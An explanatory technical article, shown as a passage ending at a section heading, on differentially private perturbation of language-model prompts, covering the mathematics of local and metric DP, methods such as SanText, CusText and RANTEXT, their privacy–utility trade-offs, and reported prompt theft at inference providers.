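# Differentially private text perturbation for language model prompts: privacy, lost usefulness, and denoising

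## Why people add noise to text before sending it to a language model

Differentially private text perturbation is a way to keep the content of a request from the company that runs a language model. Software on the user's device randomly changes the text before sending it, either by replacing words or by adding random numbers to the vectors that represent them. The amount of randomness follows from differential privacy (DP), a mathematical definition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for publishing statistics about databases. The company receives only the altered version and cannot be sure what the original was. The changes usually make the request worse, so much of the research concerns how to still get a useful answer.

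A prompt is the question or instruction that a user sends to a language model, often with a pasted document. Encryption protects the prompt as it crosses the internet, but the server has to decrypt it because the model computes on plain text. Anyone with enough access to the server can then read it.

### Who reads a prompt on the server

In 2026 the industrial security company Dragos tested whether anyone was reading the prompts people send to AI services. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, and security journalists described the method. Between July and November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working login keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, that opened only empty accounts. As Constantin (2026) explained in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught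 3 hacked providers*, any use of a planted secret meant that someone had read the prompt containing it.

Attackers stole data from three inference providers, companies that run models on their own hardware for paying customers. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew of it until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. These included requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attackers were probably copying traffic as it arrived. Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which means the provider promises not to store the prompt. Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, wrote that a privacy flag doesn't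 help when the attacker is already inside.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. Sellers on an inference marketplace offered the lowest prices and logged their customers' requests. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. One planted link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the whole prompt.

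Dragos sells security products, so it has an interest in such findings, but the companies involved have confirmed parts of them. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests on to many providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. Together AI, one of the providers on OpenRouter's list of security notices, told customers in *Security event* (2026) that some prompts from June and July had leaked.

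A fetched link is weaker evidence than a used key, because software can fetch a link without anyone reading the prompt. According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax attributed its link-fetching to an automatic security monitor, which it has since disabled on the routes it had confirmed. But the count of three breaches is probably too low, because planted keys can't detect a thief who copies prompts and never tries the keys.

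A prompt can remain stored after the request is answered because of a break-in, a careless reseller, or a change in the provider's terms. Since June 2026, for example, Anthropic has required businesses that use its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, though it has since said it will soften the rule.

### The threat model

In security research, a threat model is a statement of whom one trusts and whom one defends against. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) set out the usual one for prompts in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*. The user trusts a local environment, which may be a single laptop or, where a bank stands between its customers and a model, may also include the bank's own computers. The user trusts neither the connection nor the remote model, so all protection has to happen locally before anything is sent.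 When the answer comes back, local software may repair it before the user reads it.

The attacker wants the content of the request, unlike in attacks that extract a model's training data or trick a model into breaking its rules. The attacker may be an outsider who has broken in, or the provider itself. Researchers often assume an "honest but curious" provider, which runs the service as agreed but also reads whatever arrives. Differential privacy's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and the exact noise level, as long as the random draws stay secret.

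Other defences each have a gap that noise might fill. Running an open model on your own computer keeps the prompt off other people's servers, but the strongest models are available only as remote services. Hardware can isolate part of the processor from the rest of the machine, in principle even from the operator, but this protection depends on the software running inside the isolated area. On 8 November 2026, an intruder got into a NEAR AI server through a flaw in its model-serving program. According to the company's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

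The simplest defence is to delete the secrets. A filter can find and remove an AWS key, but a paragraph about an illness or a lawsuit is harder to filter because the subject itself is the secret and any detail may reveal it. Ganesh and colleagues point to several attacks that used the remaining context to infer what a filter had removed. Adding noise to the whole text doesn't require identifying the sensitive parts first.

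Adding noise to prompts is still mostly a research method. Ganesh and colleagues examined 11 publicly available tools for protecting prompts and found that none used differential privacy. Nearly half relied on local models, and the others on filtering or protected hardware.

### Where the noise can go in

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses a table to replace each token with a fixed list of numbers called a token embedding. Training tends to give similar embeddings to tokens that occur in similar contexts, so "asthma" lies closer to "bronchitis" than to "mortgage". The model's layers then transform these embeddings into hidden states, which also reflect the words around each token. A separate program called an encoder can condense a whole passage into one list of numbers, a text embedding.

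One way to add noise is for the user's device to replace some words in the prompt with others before sending it. The result is still ordinary text, so any chatbot accepts it and the user can read exactly what was sent. According to *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (Edemacu and Wu, 2024), most commercial models accept only text through a standard interface, so for these models the noise has to be added to the text itself.

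The user's device can also add random noise to each token's embedding vector. It can then send the word nearest to the noisy vector, which again requires only an ordinary text interface. Or it can send the noisy vectors directly, but then the server must accept vectors and the user needs a copy of the model's embedding table. In practice, this requires a model whose internals are public or a provider that cooperates. Sending vectors instead of text gives no protection without the noise, because each token has one fixed vector in the table, and anyone with the table can turn an unaltered vector back into its word.

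The deepest place to add noise is in the hidden states or a text embedding. Sending hidden states requires split inference, in which the first layer or layers of the model run on the user's device and the rest run on the server. The provider must share those first layers and accept intermediate results as input, and the device must be powerful enough to run its layers. A text embedding suits a server that works on one vector per passage, such as a search or classification service, or a model trained to take such a vector as input. With an embedding, the device adds noise once for the whole text instead of once per word, which makes a large difference to the privacy accounting.

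### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy began with a trusted curator who holds everybody's records and publishes statistics about them. Let A be a randomized algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every set of possible outputs O,

Pr(A(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ O) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.1, so one person's presence in the data hardly changes what anyone can observe. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for failure and is zero in the definitions that follow.

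A person who writes to a chatbot has no trusted curator. Local differential privacy removes that role: each user randomizes their own data before releasing it. A satisfies ε-local DP if, for any two inputs x and x′ whatsoever,

Pr(A(x) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(x′) ∈ O)

The inequality looks almost the same, but D and D′ were near-identical datasets, while x and x′ may have nothing in common.

Adding noise to words works like randomized response, a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. People answer an embarrassing question with the help of a random device, so no single answer reveals the truth about them. Suppose the vocabulary has three words: "asthma", "bronchitis" and "mortgage". The device sends the true word with probability 1/2 and each of the other two with probability 1/4.

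Suppose someone on the server sees "asthma". The probability of this output was 1/2 if the user wrote "asthma" and 1/4 if the user wrote "bronchitis" or "mortgage". The ratio is 2, the largest for any two inputs and any output, so e^ε = 2 and ε = ln 2, about 0.69. An observer who initially thought the three words equally likely now gives "asthma" a probability of 1/2, up from 1/3. In general, seeing the output can change the observer's odds between any two candidate words by a factor of at most e^ε.

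With three words that is a tolerable bargain. With a real vocabulary it is not. For k words, randomized response keeps the true one with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

If k is 50,000 and ε is still ln 2, a word survives about once in 25,000 times, and the server receives gibberish. To keep each word half of the time, e^ε must rise to 49,999, which puts ε at about 10.8. An observer unsure which of two words was the original can then become almost certain. This problem comes more from the definition of local DP than from this particular method. Local DP gives every pair of inputs the same protection, however unrelated they are, so "asthma" must turn into "mortgage", "the", or a fragment of Finnish nearly as often as any other word does.

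### From locations to words

The solution came from work on location data. In 2013 Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis, Miguel Andrés, Nicolás Bordenabe and Catuscia Palamidessi generalized differential privacy by letting the strength of the bound depend on a distance between the inputs. In a companion paper that year, they applied the idea to people who want to find, say, a nearby restaurant without revealing exactly where they are. The phone reports a random point, with a probability that falls exponentially with its distance from the true location. If ε is ln 2 per kilometre, the probabilities of reporting any given point from two street corners a kilometre apart differ by at most a factor of 2. For two places ten kilometres apart, the limit is a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The service can therefore learn which town the user is in but has great difficulty learning which building.

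This relaxation is metric differential privacy, also written d_χ-privacy. For a distance d, the condition is

Pr(A(x) ∈ O) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr(A(x′) ∈ O)

If all pairs of different inputs are at distance 1, the formula reduces to local DP. In 2019, Natasha Fernandes, Mark Dras and Annabelle McIver replaced the map with embeddings for documents, and in 2020 Oluwaseyi Feyisetan and colleagues did the same for single words.

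Suppose that in the three-word vocabulary, "asthma" and "bronchitis" are at distance 1 from each other, "mortgage" is at distance 5 from both, and ε is still ln 2. The probability of any given output can then differ by at most a factor of 2 between the two illnesses, but by up to a factor of 32 between "mortgage" and either illness. The looser bound allows the output to preserve more of the original meaning, but it gives weaker privacy between distant words. One rule that meets these bounds appears below beside randomized response.

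| True word | Randomized response: chance of sending asthma / bronchitis / mortgage | Metric DP rule: chance of sending asthma / bronchitis / mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| asthma | 50% / 25% / 25% | 64% / 32% / 4% |
| bronchitis | 25% / 50% / 25% | 32% / 64% / 4% |
| mortgage | 25% / 25% / 50% | 2% / 2% / 96% |

Under the metric rule, a question about asthma nearly always remains a question about a lung disease, so the answer may still be useful. But an observer who sees "mortgage", and had considered the three words equally likely, can be 92% sure that the user wrote it, compared with 50% under randomized response. Metric DP hides which illness the user asked about but does little to hide that they asked about one, which may be enough for some users but not for others.

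The ε of a metric guarantee is a rate per unit of distance, so the protection it describes also depends on how distance is measured. Unlike distances in kilometres, distances between embeddings are learned in training and vary from one embedding table to another. An ε of 10 under one table may therefore describe quite a different level of protection from an ε of 10 under another, and neither is comparable with an ε of 10 in plain local DP.

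All these definitions share two further properties. The first, composition, means that the privacy budgets of several randomized outputs add up when the outputs are computed from the same data. A method that randomizes a prompt word by word therefore uses more total budget on longer prompts. The second, post-processing, means that no computation on a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the raw data again. A device, a server or an attacker can therefore process the noisy text in any way, and the stated bound still holds.

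### Three views and four questions

Researchers who accept this framework still disagree about how to use it.

One view is that the device should perturb the whole text, because nobody can list in advance everything that might identify a person or reveal a sensitive subject. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on prompt privacy, covering methods of every kind. More than half tried to protect the entire prompt or its embeddings, and more than half did not discuss where their method might fail.

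Others would perturb only the sensitive parts of a prompt. Adding noise to "please summarise" protects nobody and may ruin the request, so they use the privacy budget on names, diagnoses and sums of money. This method depends on identifying the sensitive parts correctly, since anything missed is sent unaltered.

The remaining approach is to perturb the text and then denoise it. The device adds as much noise as privacy requires, and a later step, on the device or on the server, removes or offsets its effect. Supporters rely on the post-processing rule, under which the repair does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but an attacker may attempt the same repair.

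The three camps part on these questions:

- What does the formal guarantee cover once a whole prompt, and not a single word, has left the device?
- How much usefulness does the noise cost, and on which tasks? Someone drafting a marathon plan, to take an example from Ganesh and colleagues, can put up with a rough answer that a company summarizing confidential reports cannot.
- How much of the original text can an attacker recover from the noisy version in practice, whatever the value of ε?
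- Can denoising help the user without giving the same help to the attacker?

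## Perturbing the whole text: noise on word vectors, then the nearest word

Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues at Amazon (2019) presented the best-known method for perturbing a whole text in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, with search queries and survey answers in mind. They argued that a person's choice of words can identify them even when none of the words is a name or a phone number, so their method can change any word, sensitive or not. They wanted the output to be ordinary text and assumed that most tasks depend more on a word's general meaning than on the exact word.

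### The mechanism step by step

The method needs a public table of word vectors. A common choice is GloVe, which covers 400,000 words with up to 300 numbers each. For every word in the text, the device does the following:

1. It looks up the word's vector.
2. It draws a random direction, with all directions equally likely. To do so, it draws n numbers from a bell curve, where n is the number of dimensions, and scales the result to length 1.
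3. It draws a length from a Gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/ε.
4. It multiplies the direction by the length and adds the result to the word's vector.
5. It outputs the vocabulary word whose vector lies nearest to this noisy point.

Metric DP requires the probability density of the noise to fall as e^(−ε·r) with the distance r from the true word, equally in all directions. In n dimensions, the surface area of a sphere of radius r grows as r^(n−1). Multiplying the density by this area gives r^(n−1) · e^(−ε·r), so the length of the noise follows a Gamma distribution, with mean n/ε and standard deviation √n/ε. With n = 300 and ε = 10, the length averages 30 with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so almost every draw falls between 25 and 35.

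The privacy proof takes only a few lines. Write φ(w) for the vector of word w, and let z be any noisy point. The density at z is proportional to e^(−ε·‖z − φ(w)‖) if the user wrote w, and to e^(−ε·‖z − φ(w′)‖) if the user wrote w′. By the triangle inequality, the two distances in the exponents differ by at most ‖φ(w) − φ(w′)‖. The two densities therefore differ by a factor of at most

e^(ε·‖φ(w) − φ(w′)‖)

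This holds at every point, so it also holds for the whole region of points that round to a given output word. That is metric DP, with the straight-line distance between word vectors as the metric. The device perturbs each word of a text independently, so the factors multiply and the distances add. The proof compares only texts with the same number of words, and the method does not hide a text's length.

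Feyisetan and colleagues tested how well the method hides single words by running about 319,000 words through it 1,000 times each. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors and ε = 5, no word came back unchanged more than 500 times, and every word produced at least 300 different outputs. They also tested the method against a program that tries to tell whether a system was trained on a particular user's search queries. The program succeeded every time against two older ways of scrambling queries, but did no better than guessing against the new method with 300-dimensional vectors and ε up to 23.

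### Why a word stays the same or becomes an unrelated one

In practice, the method rarely replaces words with near-synonyms, even though it should do so most of the time. The reason is the geometry of the word vectors. *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured the distances between word vectors for 5,000 random words in each of several tables. In the 300-dimensional GloVe table, a word's nearest neighbour is on average about 5.8 away.

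Noise of length 30 can leave the original word nearest, even though it is about five times as long as the distance to the nearest neighbour. A random direction in 300 dimensions is almost at right angles to any other given direction, so only about 1.7 of the noise's 30 units point towards or away from any particular word. For a neighbour to become nearer than the original, the noise has to carry the point more than halfway towards it, which is 2.9 units. A typical noisy point ends up 30.0 from the original word and about 30.6 from that word's nearest neighbour.

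The table shows the results at three settings, assuming the average neighbour distance and a bell curve for the noise in any one direction.

| ε | Average length of the noise | Typical movement towards or away from one given word | Chance that the nearest neighbour ends up closer than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 3.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 30 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.9 | 0.04% |

The last column compares the original with only one other word, and the vocabulary holds almost 400,000 more, each in its own direction. At ε = 10, one of them may well be closer to the noisy vector than the original is. That word is usually a distant one, because distant words are so numerous and noise large enough to dislodge the original gives close neighbours little advantage. By the same arithmetic, the nearest neighbour ends up closer to the noisy vector than the second-nearest only about 56% of the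 time, and closer than the 101st-nearest about 72% of the time.

Asghar and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. They sorted the outputs into the original word, its 100 nearest neighbours and everything else. The method returned almost only distant words at low ε and almost only the original word at high ε, and it returned few close neighbours at any setting. They compare this to adding noise to the home states of Americans and then rounding to the nearest state. A resident of Kansas often lands in a neighbouring state, while a resident of Hawaii lands in the ocean, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. Nearly every word in a 300-dimensional vocabulary is isolated in the same way.

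Asghar and colleagues perturbed a short medical note about a patient called Maria Gonzalez, using 100-dimensional GloVe vectors and ε = 10. "Maria", "patient", "clinic" and "diagnosed" stayed the same, but "Gonzalez" became "carvalho" and "depression" became "evanston", a city in Illinois. When they asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar, it wrote a fluent sentence saying that the patient "was diagnosed in Evanston", with no mention of depression.

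Other vocabularies behave similarly. In *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT*, Qu, Kong and colleagues (2021) applied the method to the token embeddings of BERT, a language model from Google. They perturbed "emotions" 1,000 times at ε = 100. About 140 runs returned the word unchanged, and the rest produced more than 800 different words. The most frequent replacements included "emotion" and "moods", but also "organizations".

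Asghar and colleagues propose a fix that leaves the noise unchanged. Once the device has found the nearest word, it ranks the rest of the vocabulary by distance from that word and draws the final output at random, favouring closer words. The first neighbour then counts as one step away, however far off it really is. Because this step uses only the noisy result, the post-processing rule applies and the privacy guarantee still holds. The fix produced a much more even mix of original words, close neighbours and distant words, though it needs tuning for each vocabulary. It turns many unchanged words into near-synonyms, but it does not bring back a word that has already jumped to a distant part of the vocabulary.

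### An unstated choice that changed the results

The original paper shows far more sensible replacements than this geometry allows, such as "football" and "lacrosse" for "hockey". Carpentier, Zhao and colleagues (2024) could not at first reproduce them in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, a paper mainly about predicting whether a perturbed prompt will still be useful. The likely cause was the last step of the method. The published algorithm outputs the word nearest to the noisy point, which an exact search finds by comparing that point with every vector in the table. Approximate search libraries organize the vectors in advance and check only the part of the table likely to contain the nearest word, so they are much faster but sometimes miss it.

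Carpentier and colleagues found an approximate search library in a public Amazon code repository that cites the paper and is described as using the same algorithm. They do not assume that the original experiments used this code. They ran the method with and without approximate search, using 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, and perturbed three words 1,000 times each. The table gives the number of times each word came back unchanged at ε = 19, the strongest noise they tried on these words.

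| Word | Approximate search | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| encryption | 315 | 995 |
| hockey | 593 | 996 |
| spacecraft | 385 | 985 |

The approximate version also gave replacements like those in the original paper, such as "encrypted" and "cryptographic" for "encryption". Over the whole vocabulary at ε = 25, it returned the original word about 11% of the time, close to the published figure. The exact version returned the original word more than 99% of the time, so a user who followed the paper as written at this setting would send almost all of the text unchanged.

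The worked example suggests why the choice of search method matters so much. The noisy point is almost as close to thousands of other words as it is to the original, so a search that skips part of the vocabulary can easily miss the nearest word. Much of the apparent privacy then came from the search's mistakes, and little from the calibrated noise.

Both versions still have the same formal guarantee, because each search uses only the noisy point and a public table, and post-processing preserves the guarantee. At this setting the guarantee is too loose to distinguish them. For two words 5.8 apart and ε = 25, it allows the probabilities of an output to differ by a factor of e^145, which rules out nothing in practice. The finding also casts doubt on the earlier privacy test. At ε = 23, an exact search would have left nearly all the queries unchanged, so the program that tried to recognize them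 would probably have succeeded.

In the experiments, the effect of a given ε also depended heavily on the embedding table. At ε = 35 on 300-dimensional GloVe, the exact version returned all three test words unchanged every time. When Carpentier and colleagues used ε = 35 with the 1,024-dimensional token embeddings of BART, another language model, and added the ranking repair, the text became a string of fragments from several languages, some unprintable. They had switched to token embeddings because a table like GloVe has no vectors for words outside its vocabulary, and these are often rare names of people and places, which most need protecting.

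### Noise that fits the vocabulary better

Several later methods also add noise to word vectors but change its shape. The original noise has the same size everywhere, although some parts of the vocabulary are crowded and others nearly empty. Arnold, Yesilbas and Weinzierl (2023) explain in *Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax* that with large noise, a method cannot distinguish relevant neighbours from irrelevant ones in a crowded region. In a sparse region, the word nearest to the noisy point is usually the original, so an attacker can recover it.

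In 2020 Zekun Xu and colleagues addressed sparse regions by using the Mahalanobis distance to shape the noise as an ellipsoid instead of a sphere. The noise reaches further in directions where the word vectors vary most, so an isolated word has a better chance of landing near another word. Asghar and colleagues accept that this helps isolated words, but they expect the method to keep returning either the original or a distant word because it still ends with a search for the nearest vector. They inferred this from the geometry and did not test the Mahalanobis version.

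Another variant measures distance in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits hierarchical relations, such as London being part of England. Arnold and colleagues found that as the noise grows, the output drifts towards a list of nouns. In one example, "before" turned into "1979". To preserve grammar, their version has the device take the first of the 20 words nearest to the noisy point that has the same part of speech as the original. At ε = 10, this raised the share of words that kept their grammatical category from about half to 81%.

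Arnold and colleagues report that privacy stayed comparable, but the formal argument has a gap. The device uses the original word again to check the part of speech, and the post-processing guarantee covers only steps that don't use that word. An observer who sees a verb can be more confident that the user wrote a verb, and the original proof no longer bounds how much more confident.

*1-Diffractor* (2024) changes the geometry most. It sorts the vocabulary into one-dimensional lists, and the device moves each word a random number of places up or down a list. Suppose the probability falls by a factor of e^ε with each place and ε = 1. The word then stays the same about 46% of the time, moves to each of its two immediate neighbours about 17% of the time, and moves two places in either direction about 6% of the time each. Adjacent words in a list are always one place apart, which removes the large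 gap that isolated each word from its nearest neighbour.

Moving along a list also takes much less computation than searching a table. An exact search on GloVe goes through 400,000 vectors of 300 numbers for every word of the text, and *1-Diffractor* reports large gains in speed over earlier metric DP methods. However, a line cannot preserve all the neighbours that a word has in 300 dimensions, and some adjacent words on a list may have little in common. The best way to combine several lists and several embedding tables is still an open question.

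### Sending the noisy vectors themselves

A device can also stop after step 4 and send the noisy vectors without rounding them to words. Qu and colleagues call this token representation privatization and compare it with the version that outputs text. Both have the same formal guarantee, because rounding is only post-processing. Anyone who receives the vectors can round them, so they reveal at least as much as the words.

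Qu and colleagues tested this simple attack on movie reviews. It recovered 1.5% of the original tokens at ε = 50, 34% at ε = 100, and 95% at ε = 175. Even at ε = 175, the noise moved each token more than twice the average distance to its near neighbours, but as with GloVe, most of that movement was sideways rather than toward a neighbour.

Rounding a noisy vector to the nearest word discards information, but it also removes the noise completely whenever the nearest word is the original one. When Qu and colleagues trained BERT for a task on perturbed data, the rounded text often gave better accuracy than the unrounded vectors. When they first trained BERT further on large amounts of perturbed public text, the vectors gave better accuracy at high noise, because BERT could then use the information that rounding discards.

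When Qu and colleagues let this extra training adjust the token embedding table as well, the table changed so that the noise altered fewer tokens. Accuracy rose and privacy fell, although ε stayed the same, so they froze the table. A provider that supplies the table to its users could weaken their protection in the same way, by spacing the vectors further apart, without changing the stated ε.

### Noise on the whole matrix: DP-Forward

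The methods so far add noise to each word separately and offer metric DP. *DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to the text as a whole and aims for local DP, a stricter guarantee. It uses split inference, in which the user's device runs BERT's embedding table and anywhere from none to all of its layers. This produces a matrix with one row per token and one column per dimension. The device scales the matrix to a fixed overall length C, so that the matrices of any two texts differ by at most 2C, then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that bound and sends the result.

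The noise comes from a matrix Gaussian distribution, so it can be larger in some rows or columns than in others. An earlier method of this kind used a condition that is sufficient for differential privacy but much stricter than necessary, and its noise grew with the size of the matrix. Du and colleagues derived the exact condition, which does not depend on the matrix's size. For a text of 128 tokens with 768 numbers each and ε = 8, this reduced the variance of the noise from over 100 million to about 0.6. In their experiments, equal, independent noise on every entry worked best, so the more general distribution gave no advantage.

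Even this smaller noise overwhelms the individual numbers. If the matrix has an overall length of 1, each of its 98,304 entries is typically about 0.003, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.8. The model can work well only if it is trained on noisy inputs and few layers come after the noise. In classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, adding noise right after the embedding table gave 63% accuracy at the largest privacy budget in the comparison, where guessing gives about 50%. Adding it at the very end of BERT gave 91% at the same budget, against 92% without noise. Du and colleagues calculated that budget assuming that a shuffling step hides which user sent what. Under the plain local guarantee, with noise at the very end, accuracy was 87% at ε = 8 and 60% at ε = 1.

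DP-Forward therefore works best when the device runs nearly the whole model and the server does only the final classification. This is feasible on a laptop for BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. A user who could run that much of a large chat model would have little need to send the prompt to a server.

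## Perturbing the whole text: drawing a replacement from a weighted list

Adding noise to a word's vector and then searching for the nearest word usually returns either the original or an unrelated word. A device can instead weight each word in a list of candidates by its similarity to the original and draw the replacement directly from the list. Most methods of this kind use the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007 for choosing one item from a list under differential privacy.

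### How the exponential mechanism works

The device needs a scoring function u(x, y), which is higher the better candidate y would replace the original word x. It also needs the sensitivity Δ, the most that any candidate's score can change when the original word changes. It then draws y with a probability proportional to

exp(ε · u(x, y) / 2Δ)

Dividing the weights by their sum gives the probabilities. If the user had written x′ instead of x, each score would move by at most Δ, so each weight, and so the sum of the weights, would change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of any output can therefore change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) · e^(ε/2) = e^ε, as local DP requires. The proof assumes that x and x′ have the same list of candidates, and several designs for text break this assumption.

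Suppose the list has three candidates. The original word scores 1, a near-synonym scores 0.8 and an unrelated word scores 0. With ε = 2 and a sensitivity of 1, the weights are e^1, e^0.8 and e^0, or about 2.72, 2.23 and 1. The device sends the original word 46% of the time, the near-synonym 37% and the unrelated word 17%. The text stays fairly readable, but an observer can't be sure that any given word is the original.

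A real vocabulary has thousands of unrelated words. If 10,000 words score 0 instead of just one word, each still has a weight of 1, but their combined weight exceeds that of all the other words. The device then keeps the original word about 0.03% of the time and sends an unrelated word more than 99.9% of the time. Researchers call this the long-tail problem. Raising ε reduces the problem only slowly. The device needs an ε of about 19 to keep the original word half the time, and it still sends an unrelated word 42% of the time and the near-synonym only 8% of the time.

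### SanText: the whole vocabulary as the list

Yue, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization*, used the entire vocabulary as the list for every word. Their method, SanText, gives each candidate y for replacing a word x the weight exp(−ε · d(x, y) / 2), where d is the distance between their word vectors, so closer words get larger weights. The triangle inequality gives metric DP, as it does for the noise-and-search method.

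The device can compute all the probabilities in advance. Processing a dataset of movie reviews took about 2 minutes, compared with 117 minutes for noise and search. But the table of probabilities grows with the square of the vocabulary size. *Cape* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later method, reports that SanText ran out of memory on Wikipedia text with about 222,000 different words.

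Yue and colleagues trained BERT to classify perturbed movie reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 51% at ε = 1, 58% at ε = 2 and 84% at ε = 3, compared with about 50% for guessing and 93% for unperturbed text. The noise-and-search method reached only 53% at ε = 3.

The long tail explains the sudden jump between ε = 2 and ε = 3. Suppose a word's nearest neighbour is 6 units away and 14,000 other words are all 8 units away. SanText then keeps the original word 0.4% of the time at ε = 1, 18% at ε = 2 and 92% at ε = 3, and it picks the nearest neighbour less than 1% of the time at each setting. The measurements by Wu and colleagues follow the same pattern. Rouge-L, a measure of how much of the original word sequence survives, rose from 1% at ε = 1 to 13%, then 71%, then 99% at ε = 6. SanText avoids the search, but it still tends to return either the original or a distant word. Its higher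 accuracy came largely from leaving more words unchanged.

The experiments also shortened the tail by limiting the list to words that occur in the dataset, about 14,700 for the movie reviews. A user with a single prompt could not shorten it this way.

A second version, SanText+, treats the most frequent tenth of the vocabulary as harmless. It sends a frequent word unchanged 70% of the time and otherwise draws a replacement from the less frequent words. This raised accuracy at ε = 1 from 51% to 78%. SanText+ never replaces a less frequent word with a frequent one, so an observer who sees a frequent word can be certain that the user wrote it.

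### CusText: a short fixed list

Chen, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy*, removed the tail. Before processing any text, their program, CusText, divides the vocabulary into groups of 20. It picks any ungrouped word, groups it with the 19 nearest ungrouped words, and repeats until it has used up the vocabulary. Each word's group serves as its list of replacements. CusText scales the scores within a group to a range of 1 and applies the exponential mechanism.

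At ε = 1, this method keeps the original word at most 8% of the time, because no candidate's weight can be more than e^0.5, or about 1.65, times another's. But an observer always learns which group the original word came from, because the output always comes from the same group. With the 65,713-word vocabulary that Chen and colleagues used, this narrows the original word to 20 possibilities, however small ε is.

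CusText's proof of ε-DP is correct for two words in the same group, and it defines "adjacent" inputs as words that share a list. The method falls short of local DP because it doesn't protect words in different groups from being told apart. Wu and colleagues note that CusText's privacy score against a 20-guess attack would be close to zero, since an attacker who guesses all 20 words in the group always includes the original.

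Chen and colleagues compared the methods on movie reviews after converting SanText's metric budget into an ordinary one. At ε = 1 to 3, SanText was no more accurate than guessing, and CusText reached 70% to 72% accuracy, compared with 91% for unperturbed text. They described the privacy levels as similar, but SanText's budget covered the whole vocabulary and CusText's covered 20 words.

The grouping also treats words unequally. A word that the program reaches late gets whatever neighbours remain, and these may have little to do with it. Chen and colleagues measured this inequality with an attack that perturbs the same text repeatedly and counts the most common output for each word, using vectors that place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. At ε = 3, the attacker needed about 31,000 repetitions to identify "car" with 95% confidence but only 320 for "she". The usefulness of the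 output also varies. In a sample that Wu and colleagues printed, "slow" became "went".

Reducing the group size to five made CusText slightly more accurate at high levels of protection, but its protection against a BERT model that guessed the original words never exceeded 96%, even at ε = 0.001.

The method also leaves words outside its vocabulary unchanged, except for numbers. A version called CusText+ leaves stop words unchanged too, which are common words such as "the" and "of". Tong, Chen and colleagues (2023) later attacked CusText+ in *InferDPT*, recovering 40% of the original tokens at ε = 0.01, and blamed the short lists. But at that budget the device chooses almost evenly among 20 words and keeps the original only about 5% of the time, so most of the 40% probably came from the words that CusText+ never changes.

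### RANTEXT: a list of random length

InferDPT, which appeared in a journal in 2025, is a system for getting useful text from a remote model without sending it the original document. Its perturbation method, RANTEXT, builds a new list every time it replaces a token:

1. It deletes any token outside a vocabulary of 11,000 common English tokens from GPT-4's own token list.
2. It draws a vector of random noise and measures its length, r.
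3. It lists every token whose embedding lies within distance r of the original's.
4. It gives a token at distance d the score 1 − d/r and draws one with the exponential mechanism.

The list is usually much longer than CusText's 20 words and shorter than the full vocabulary. Any token has some chance of appearing on it, so an observer can't rule out a word just because it is in the wrong group. Deleting tokens outside the vocabulary hides rare names but also removes them from the request, which Tong and colleagues blame for some of the loss in quality.

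The privacy theorem holds only for tokens on a single list, but the observer wants to compare two possible originals, and each would have had its own list. Wu and colleagues add a budget of about 9 for the noise in step 2, for a total of ε + 9. That sum would be valid if the list depended only on a noisy version of the original embedding, but the noise determines only the list's radius, and the list is always centred on the exact original. So neither the theorem nor the sum proves a bound for the whole method.

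RANTEXT did well against a simple attack that looks for the original among the ten tokens nearest to each replacement. At ε = 6, it protected more than 90% of tokens on average across news articles, Wikipedia text and scientific papers. Only 5% of its replacements were synonyms of the original, compared with 70% for CusText+.

The same distant replacements make the perturbed text hard to use directly. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a language model correctly classified 58% of movie reviews perturbed with RANTEXT at ε = 6 and reached 80% only at ε = 20. Tong and colleagues report much better writing, close to GPT-4's on some measures, but only after a local model that has the original document rewrites the answer.

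### Cape: adding context and grouping the candidates

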